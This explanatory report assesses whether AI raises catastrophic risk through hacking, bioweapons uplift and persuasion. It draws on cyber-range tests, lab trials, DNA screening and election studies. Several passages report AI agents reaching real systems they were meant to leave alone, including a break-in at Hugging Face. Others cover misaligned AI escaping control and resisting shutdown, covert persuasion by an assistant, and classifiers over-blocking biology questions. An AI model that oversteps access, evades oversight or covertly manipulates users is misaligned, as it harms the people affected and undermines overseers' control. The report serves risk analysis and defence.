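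Spies had used AI in this way before. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage operation in which AI agents did much of the work. The agents looked for ways in, exploited weaknesses, moved through the victims' networks and analysed what they found, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. A year later, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns that The Hacker News describes. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, therefore overstates the change when it concludes that the operation Anthropic disrupted "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare".

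### How well can AI models hack?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI hacking with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. However, the network was weakly defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as cautioning that the network had no active defenders and that a model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

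AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research. Its designers added stronger security and did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the 12th, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

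Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks a larger budget or a skilled person guiding them could improve the results.

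AISI also estimates how fast AI hacking ability is growing. It measures each task by how long a human expert needs to do it, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models have exceeded that trend, and that AISI does not yet know whether this is a single jump or a faster trend.

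AISI's Cooling Tower test is more relevant to blackouts because it simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs physical equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported earlier in 2026 that no model had completed it. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, has since reported that a model did.

None of these tests models catastrophic risk, because they measure only some of the steps. In the blackout example at the start, attackers who had stolen a password had a 0.2 chance of taking over the grid, and a takeover had a 0.1 chance of killing a million people. If AI doubled the 0.2, the overall risk would double from 1% to 2%. But the overall risk depends just as much on the 0.1, and a hacking test doesn't measure how long a blackout would last or how many people would die.

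### Long failures of power, water or finance

To cause a deadly blackout, attackers would need to get from an organisation's office computers into the systems that run its equipment, do this at many sites, and keep the power off until people died for lack of heat, clean water or medical care. The campaigns of autumn 2026 are evidence mainly for the break-in that comes before these steps. The attackers' tools automate a sequence that ends in data theft.

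Keeping the power off is probably the hardest step in a catastrophic attack on a power grid. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A catastrophic attack would have to keep the power off for weeks despite that sort of response. Stealing customer records, however often or quickly, gives attackers no practice at doing that.

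Reaching many sites at once may be easier, because organisations share suppliers. The attackers who tried 2,250 cloud accounts had taken over the digital identities of applications belonging to ConnectWise, a software company, and used them to enter its customers' systems. A break-in at a shared supplier is therefore much closer to a precursor to catastrophe than a break-in of the same size at a single shop.

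Finance is particularly exposed to this sort of failure because many banks could depend on the same cloud provider. If payments stopped for long enough, the losses could pass Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold without any deaths.

The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to its announcement *Cyber chief*. That forecast could come true without a catastrophe, for example if an attack locked a water company's billing system but clean water kept flowing.

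### Escalation to war

A cyberattack could also start a war or make one worse. The victim would have to discover the intrusion, blame another state for it, and treat it as an act of war or preparation for one. The victim would then have to retaliate, and the other side would have to respond with greater force. Most of the existential risk from this escalation would come from the weapons that states might eventually use.

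States already use AI for the first of these steps, as in the attacks on foreign ministries. Futurescot reports that in May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that others were turning AI into a weapon "often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". This is somewhat reassuring, because if states choose to stay below that threshold, they are probably trying to avoid a military response.

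AI could make that restraint less reliable. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use ARTEX, which may make it harder for victims to identify their attackers. Faster attacks leave officials less time to investigate before deciding how to respond. And because spying and sabotage can begin with the same kind of break-in, a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may assume that sabotage is planned. These problems could plausibly lead to war, but the reports on the autumn's attacks describe none that led to military retaliation.

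Espionage is better described as a risk factor for war than as a step that normally leads to it, which fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram. Most ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) is not part of this route to war, and would become relevant mainly if a government mistook the criminals for a hostile state.

### Theft of a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Stealing the weights would hurt few people directly. It would lead to a catastrophe only if the thief, or someone who got a copy from them, also completed the steps of another threat model, such as a biological attack.

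AISI ran the models in Zero Energy with their safeguards off, so the results give some idea of what a thief would obtain. A developer could not take back a stolen model. The website that hosted ARTEX removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the program clearly kept spreading. A later count found 8,427 control panels for it on the public internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal, though some panels belonged to researchers. A large AI model needs far more computing power than ARTEX, which would limit how many people could run a stolen one but probably wouldn't stop a wealthy state.

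The added danger from a stolen model also depends on what people can already download. AISI compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Overall, open-weight models lagged by four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that lag continued, thieves with a new model would be only about five months ahead of everyone else. But AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they don't, a stolen model could stay uniquely dangerous for much longer.

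Attackers don't currently need to steal model weights to use AI. The NCSC found that they use cheap open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The autumn's attacks are therefore little evidence that anyone can break into a leading AI company and copy its best model, the step this route depends on.

### One skill, two threats

Hacking ability also matters for threats that involve no human attacker. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, might need to get around security controls to copy itself, obtain more computing power or stop people from switching it off. The same skill would then contribute to two dangers, by helping criminals who misuse the model and by helping the model escape control.

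Zero Energy may even be better evidence about the second danger, because it measured what the models could do without human help. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To estimate the effect on crime, researchers would also need to compare attackers who have the models with attackers who have only other tools.

AI models have already reached real computers that they were supposed to leave alone. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so in security tests during the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In most of the cases Martin describes, the models relied on basic methods such as using exposed passwords. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests took "sustained, unsanctioned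 action" directed at real people and organisations.

These incidents are precursors in the sense that a barrier between a model and the outside world failed. A lasting loss of control also requires a system that keeps acting against people's wishes after they notice and can survive their attempts to stop it. A model that crosses a boundary while trying to finish an assigned test may not be trying to do either. Still, developers can tolerate fewer of these incidents as models become more skilled.

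### Are faster attacks more dangerous?

The NCSC itself provides much of the sceptical case. Its post of 24 November said that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, with software that does nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The attacks are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC adds that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups fundamentally. Thieves want money, so cheaper hacking should lead to more theft rather than attempts at mass murder. Past cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone, even when they cut off the electricity, as in Ukraine.

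Parts of this case may not last. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced such a rise. The claim that the attacks are not novel also applies to criminals who mostly rely on cheaper models. In Zero Energy, the strongest models invented techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The NCSC also warns that future attack tools may be harder to detect.

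More attacks can also raise the risk of catastrophe, even if individual attacks become no more effective. Suppose that each serious attack on a power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophic blackout, and that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Going from ten attacks a year to 1,000 would raise the annual risk of such a blackout from about 0.1% to about 9.5%.

But the attacks may not be independent. If engineers can disconnect the computers and run the grid by hand, the attacks may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 99% chance that this fallback would defeat every attack. The risk then can't exceed 1%, no matter how many attackers try. To know whether the surge in attacks has made a catastrophe much more likely, we would need to know how well such fallbacks work, which the statistics on stolen data don't measure.

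The sceptics therefore have a stronger argument about attackers' goals and the last steps of an attack than about what AI can do. The argument about goals could still weaken if attacks come to require less skill and money. Few people want to cause a deadly blackout, but more of them may then be able to try.

### Which defences work against both?

**Patching**, or installing updates that fix security flaws, works against many kinds of attacker. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. These measures would stop much ransomware and many attacks by states, which have no reason to use a rare technique when a common one works. They would do little against deepfake fraud, which relies on a person's trust rather than a software flaw.

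Criminals who find one company well protected can move on to another, but a state that wants to get into a particular power grid will keep trying, and may use flaws that nobody else has found. The models in Zero Energy also got through much stronger defences than most companies have, though no one was responding to them. Against such attackers, organisations also need people who can detect an intrusion quickly and equipment that works without the network. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI.

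**Early access for defenders** means that developers let trusted organisations use a new model before others can, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. AISI tested this in a two-week project on a copy of its own research platform, where staff used AI models to find and fix several real problems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also describes how AI could help to detect attacks. A fix to widely used software protects both shops and power grids, so work against everyday hacking can also reduce catastrophic risk. But if open-weight models are only four or five months behind, defenders have only about that long to act.

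Defenders may also need longer than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI favours attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes a stolen server. A hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose access to patient records, so someone has to check the changes first.

**Customer checks** can stop people who would misuse a developer's own service. They make fraud and ransomware harder, and may sometimes hinder states. Anthropic was able to disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies were using its model, though it caught them by watching for misuse, not by checking identities at the start. Attackers can avoid the checks by using illegal resellers or open-weight models, and states can build their own models. The checks also do little against a misaligned system, because the danger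 comes from the model itself.

**Protecting model weights**, by contrast, does little about today's fraud and ransomware, since criminals can manage with open models and resold access. But it matters a great deal against states and other highly skilled attackers, and it could also hinder a misaligned system that tried to copy itself out of the developer's computers. The developer's checks on customers also depend on it, because someone who steals the weights can bypass those checks. Protection helps most while the model is well ahead of freely downloadable ones.

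## Does AI's help with biology raise the risk of a catastrophe?

There are hardly any small biological attacks to learn from, because very few people try to make a pathogen and no criminal business depends on it as ransomware gangs depend on hacking. Hackers use AI every day, so researchers can count and study their break-ins, but most of the evidence on biology comes from tests of *uplift*, meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools, such as a search engine.

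### Real cases so far

The cases known by late 2026 are worrying questions and research projects, not attacks. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users around the world asked chatbots for dangerous information about pathogens. In several cases the chatbots gave detailed instructions. But asking for such information falls far short of attempting an attack, and some of those users may have been curious or testing the safeguards.

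Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in more depth. In one, scientists wanted help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's model Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In about an hour, a third user had Claude draft a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which don't spread from person to person, so they are much less likely to kill a million people.

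All these users had evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in their regions, but Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. They were working scientists, and their research could also lead to vaccines or painkillers. Some of the news coverage was more alarming than the evidence. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a single month, but Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science.

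A project like the one on bird flu could still lead to a catastrophe, because a dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory whatever its makers intended. But AI seems to have contributed little to that project. Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

### The steps to a biological catastrophe

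A deliberate attack requires someone who wants to cause mass death, knows what to make, obtains the materials, has the laboratory skill to produce the agent, and releases it. The disease must then spread faster than governments can contain it. AI most obviously helps with knowledge, since a model can explain scientific papers and turn them into a plan. It might also make up for some missing laboratory skill by helping a person work out why an experiment failed. It helps less with materials, which someone still has to buy or make. The intent normally has to come from the attacker. A misaligned AI system might have harmful aims but would still need people or machines to do the laboratory work.

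How much AI's help matters depends on whether it helps with the hardest step. Suppose an untrained person has a 50% chance of finding a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out in a laboratory, so the chance of doing both is 0.5%. A chatbot that guaranteed a workable plan would only double the overall chance, to 1%. One that instead raised the chance of laboratory success to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten, to 5%.

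Two kinds of AI could help, and they suit different people. Chatbots learn mostly from text and can answer a beginner's questions in plain language. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and propose new sequences, which are useful mainly to experts who can build and test them. Evo 2, a design tool from the Arc Institute, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that some of the designs worked when the researchers built them.

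This was the first time an AI system had designed a working viral genome, but it may be weak evidence that AI could design a new human disease. The researchers started from a harmless virus that biologists have studied for ninety years. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and then writes a slightly altered version. Eukaryote still wants researchers to stop this kind of work before the tools improve.

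Chatbots and specialised design tools are also starting to overlap. In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, the researcher used Claude to build a system that generated and optimised toxin designs. A chatbot can therefore help an expert build a specialised design tool, as well as help a novice with the basics.

### From written tests to the laboratory

AI models do extremely well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Models also help beginners on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on some tests.

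The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without those companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on safe tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

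Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked more often than the other group did. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success, or may not have helped.

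So few people completed the main tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have detected this only about 36% of the time. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. They overestimated how well novices would do in both groups and how much AI would help.

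Several things could explain the gap between written tests and lab work. Written test questions are precise and use technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Biologists also rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because such skills are easier to learn by watching.

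Another explanation is that the models were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the models recommended the wrong fragments, whereas models from 2026 recommended the right ones. This makes the trial less reassuring, because novices with today's models might do considerably better if bad advice caused many of the failures. Better chatbots would not help much if most of the failures came from poor manual skill. Measuring any improvement would require a new trial.

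*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of laboratory experience was never a reliable protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic skills. The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence, and the trial left out some difficulties, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials.

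Newer models still have weaknesses in experimental work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. But they interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. A user who can give such hints may therefore get much more out of a model than a beginner can.

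Automation could eventually remove some of the need for laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that a novice could use the laboratory to do something dangerous.

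### Novices or experts?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, defines the lower one, CB-1, as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

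This can be consistent with the Active Site trial, in which AI helped novices only a little, if at all, because Mythos 5 is a much newer model and a developer deciding on safeguards has reason to be cautious when the evidence is unclear. Developers' own trials also usually test planning, which is the part of the work AI does best. In one that Anthropic reported in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for biological tasks. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

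A hypothetical example shows why experts may matter more. Suppose that in a given year 1,000 novices want to cause a pandemic, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and five experts want to do the same, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The novices contribute a risk of about 0.1% and the experts about 0.5%. AI that made each novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed would add only 0.04 percentage points to the total, while AI that doubled each expert's chance would add 0.5 points. To add as much through novices, AI would have to make each of them six times as likely to succeed.

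The result would change if many more novices than experts wanted to do harm, or if AI persuaded people to try who would otherwise have given up. Nobody knows these numbers. How much AI helps experts in a laboratory is probably a more urgent question than how much it helps novices, but researchers know less about it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts now, although such trials would be substantially harder to design.

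### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Screening controls access to materials, so it works the same way whether the buyer used a chatbot with strong safeguards, a freely downloadable model or a textbook.

The United States announced a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA). The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding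 for up to five years.

However, the policy exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals, so it does not directly cover the lone attacker whom many people fear. Suppliers may still screen every customer, but they don't have to. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, also worries about the many benchtop machines already in use and about ways of altering DNA that don't involve ordering it. The rules apply only in the United States, though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers.

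AI could also make screening harder, because design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs on fragments of such redesigned sequences in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for screening methods that don't rely on sequences alone. One possibility is a hidden mark that identifies AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept from Google DeepMind, but the mark would help only if the makers of design tools used it and attackers could not avoid it.

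### Blocking requests and removing knowledge

A biological classifier is a separate AI system that reads a chatbot's conversations and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu researcher from using its stronger models. They didn't block the toxin research, because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, and the toxin projects involved new compounds that could also become medicines.

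Making the classifiers stricter would block more legitimate science. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that the current ones already make Claude Fable 5 hand users over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent, and it wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. That would help established laboratories but could exclude capable researchers who work outside them or in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

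Developers can also filter dangerous texts out of a model's training data. Users can't trick a model into revealing something it never learned. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, because people who download a model can remove its refusals far more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. But they can still give the model the missing documents or retrain it on them. Filtering can also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model that reasons well enough may be able to work out some of what it was never taught.

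Open-weight models are the largest gap in both safeguards, since their users can avoid any classifier and only the original developer can filter the training data. Rival developers can also copy abilities without copying the protections. Anthropic found that several Chinese companies had trained their own models on Claude's answers, and its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers concern biology. When Claude refused a request, the platform that served the chikungunya researchers sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. One company's classifier, like the protection of weights, therefore helps most while its model is well ahead of the alternatives.

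DNA screening, biological classifiers and the removal of biological texts do almost nothing about other AI harms. These measures would not have stopped the autumn's hackers or the voice fraud described earlier. If biological attacks turn out to be much harder than researchers fear, most of this work will have had little benefit.

The customer checks discussed earlier work against both fraud and biological misuse, but resellers weaken them in both cases. Several of the biologists Anthropic investigated reached Claude through resellers that hid their location. A company that used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks through fake dating profiles also used such resellers. Bans don't always last either. The chikungunya platform regained access within days of being banned.

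### Preparing for any pandemic

Gronvall regards screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccine development, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. These measures take effect after a pathogen is released, so they don't depend on identifying the attacker or controlling the AI model. They would also help after a laboratory accident, which checks on criminal intent wouldn't prevent.

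Preparedness is valuable even if nobody attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 2% chance of a natural pandemic that would kill a million people and a 0.2% chance of a deliberate one. Preparation that contained a quarter of such outbreaks would lower the yearly risk by 0.55 percentage points, including 0.5 points of natural risk. Screening that stopped half of the attacks would lower it by only 0.1 points. But preparedness can't replace screening, because screening would remove twice as much of the deliberate risk, which is the part AI might increase. An engineered disease might also spread too fast for measures that governments had planned around natural ones.

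AI can also help with these preparations. Lloyd (2026) argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The same understanding of viruses that makes a model dangerous could help scientists design a vaccine sooner, which is another reason to give trusted researchers access to abilities that developers block for everyone else. Whether this offsets the danger depends partly on how quickly a vaccine can reach people. A model can suggest one in hours, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

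## Could AI manipulation contribute to a catastrophe?

A vaccine helps end a pandemic only if enough people take it, so what people believe can affect how many of them die. Experiments show that AI can change the beliefs of people who agree to talk to it. Researchers have measured this far more thoroughly than AI's help with biological weapons, partly because volunteers can safely argue with a chatbot about a topic like taxes. Whether this persuasion could lead to a catastrophe depends on who is persuaded and what they have the power to do.

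### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by exploiting a fear. Deception, or causing somebody to believe something false, is the most familiar way to manipulate people, but manipulation doesn't require false statements. A chatbot that mentions only the true facts that favour one candidate can leave a voter badly misinformed.

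Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include deception, relationship-building and attempts to change what people pay attention to. Most experiments can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation because they measure how much people's opinions change, not whether they change for good reasons.

### How far can a conversation move people?

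Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran what are probably the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They collected almost 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, the models moved opinions about 9 points towards the side they argued for, compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

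A model's size mattered less than its later training and the instructions it was given. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found a strong correlation between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion. These findings may be compatible, since later training also improves general ability.

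Persuading people with AI doesn't require a frontier model. In one experiment, a small open-weight model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. That made it roughly as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when instructed to rely on information. The most persuasive combinations of model and method moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A model told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models seem to persuade people by making many claims, and they make more mistakes when they do.

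*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made AI write messages about as long as a debater's and send them about as slowly, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can write. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

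Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so AI may be better at mobilising sympathisers than its effect on opinions suggests.

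All these participants were paid for the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others had an ordinary assistant, then one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

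Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. If the payment had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

The covert assistant had few chances to persuade. Four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others, so mentioning basic income more often might not have helped. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing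 to recommend it.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). These figures don't measure how many voters the advertisements persuaded. We can also infer little about their effect from the experiments on conversation, because AI-generated advertisements are usually videos that people watch.

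Voters also asked chatbots for help. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, a report for NPR by McQue (2026), warned that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In a test of seven chatbots that October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's findings, adds that Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. These errors look accidental rather than manipulative, but they could still change a result if they stopped more of one party's supporters from voting than the other's.

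None of these figures measures how many votes AI changed. Some of the best evidence about AI's effect on preferences between candidates comes from a study in *Nature* that Simon describes. During campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with AI changed those preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. But few people seem to have such conversations unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

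### From persuasion to permanent rule

One fear is that AI could help a group establish an authoritarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The group would have to control a persuasive AI system, use it to reach many voters or a few powerful officials, and change what those people do. It would then have to take power with their support and make its rule permanent.

There is some evidence for the early steps. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes that AI developers have documented attempts by malicious actors to generate political content at scale. A company that runs a popular chatbot could reach far more people. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Whatever the cause, the episode showed that a change to one system can reach a huge audience at once, and that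 people easily notice a crude attempt at manipulation.

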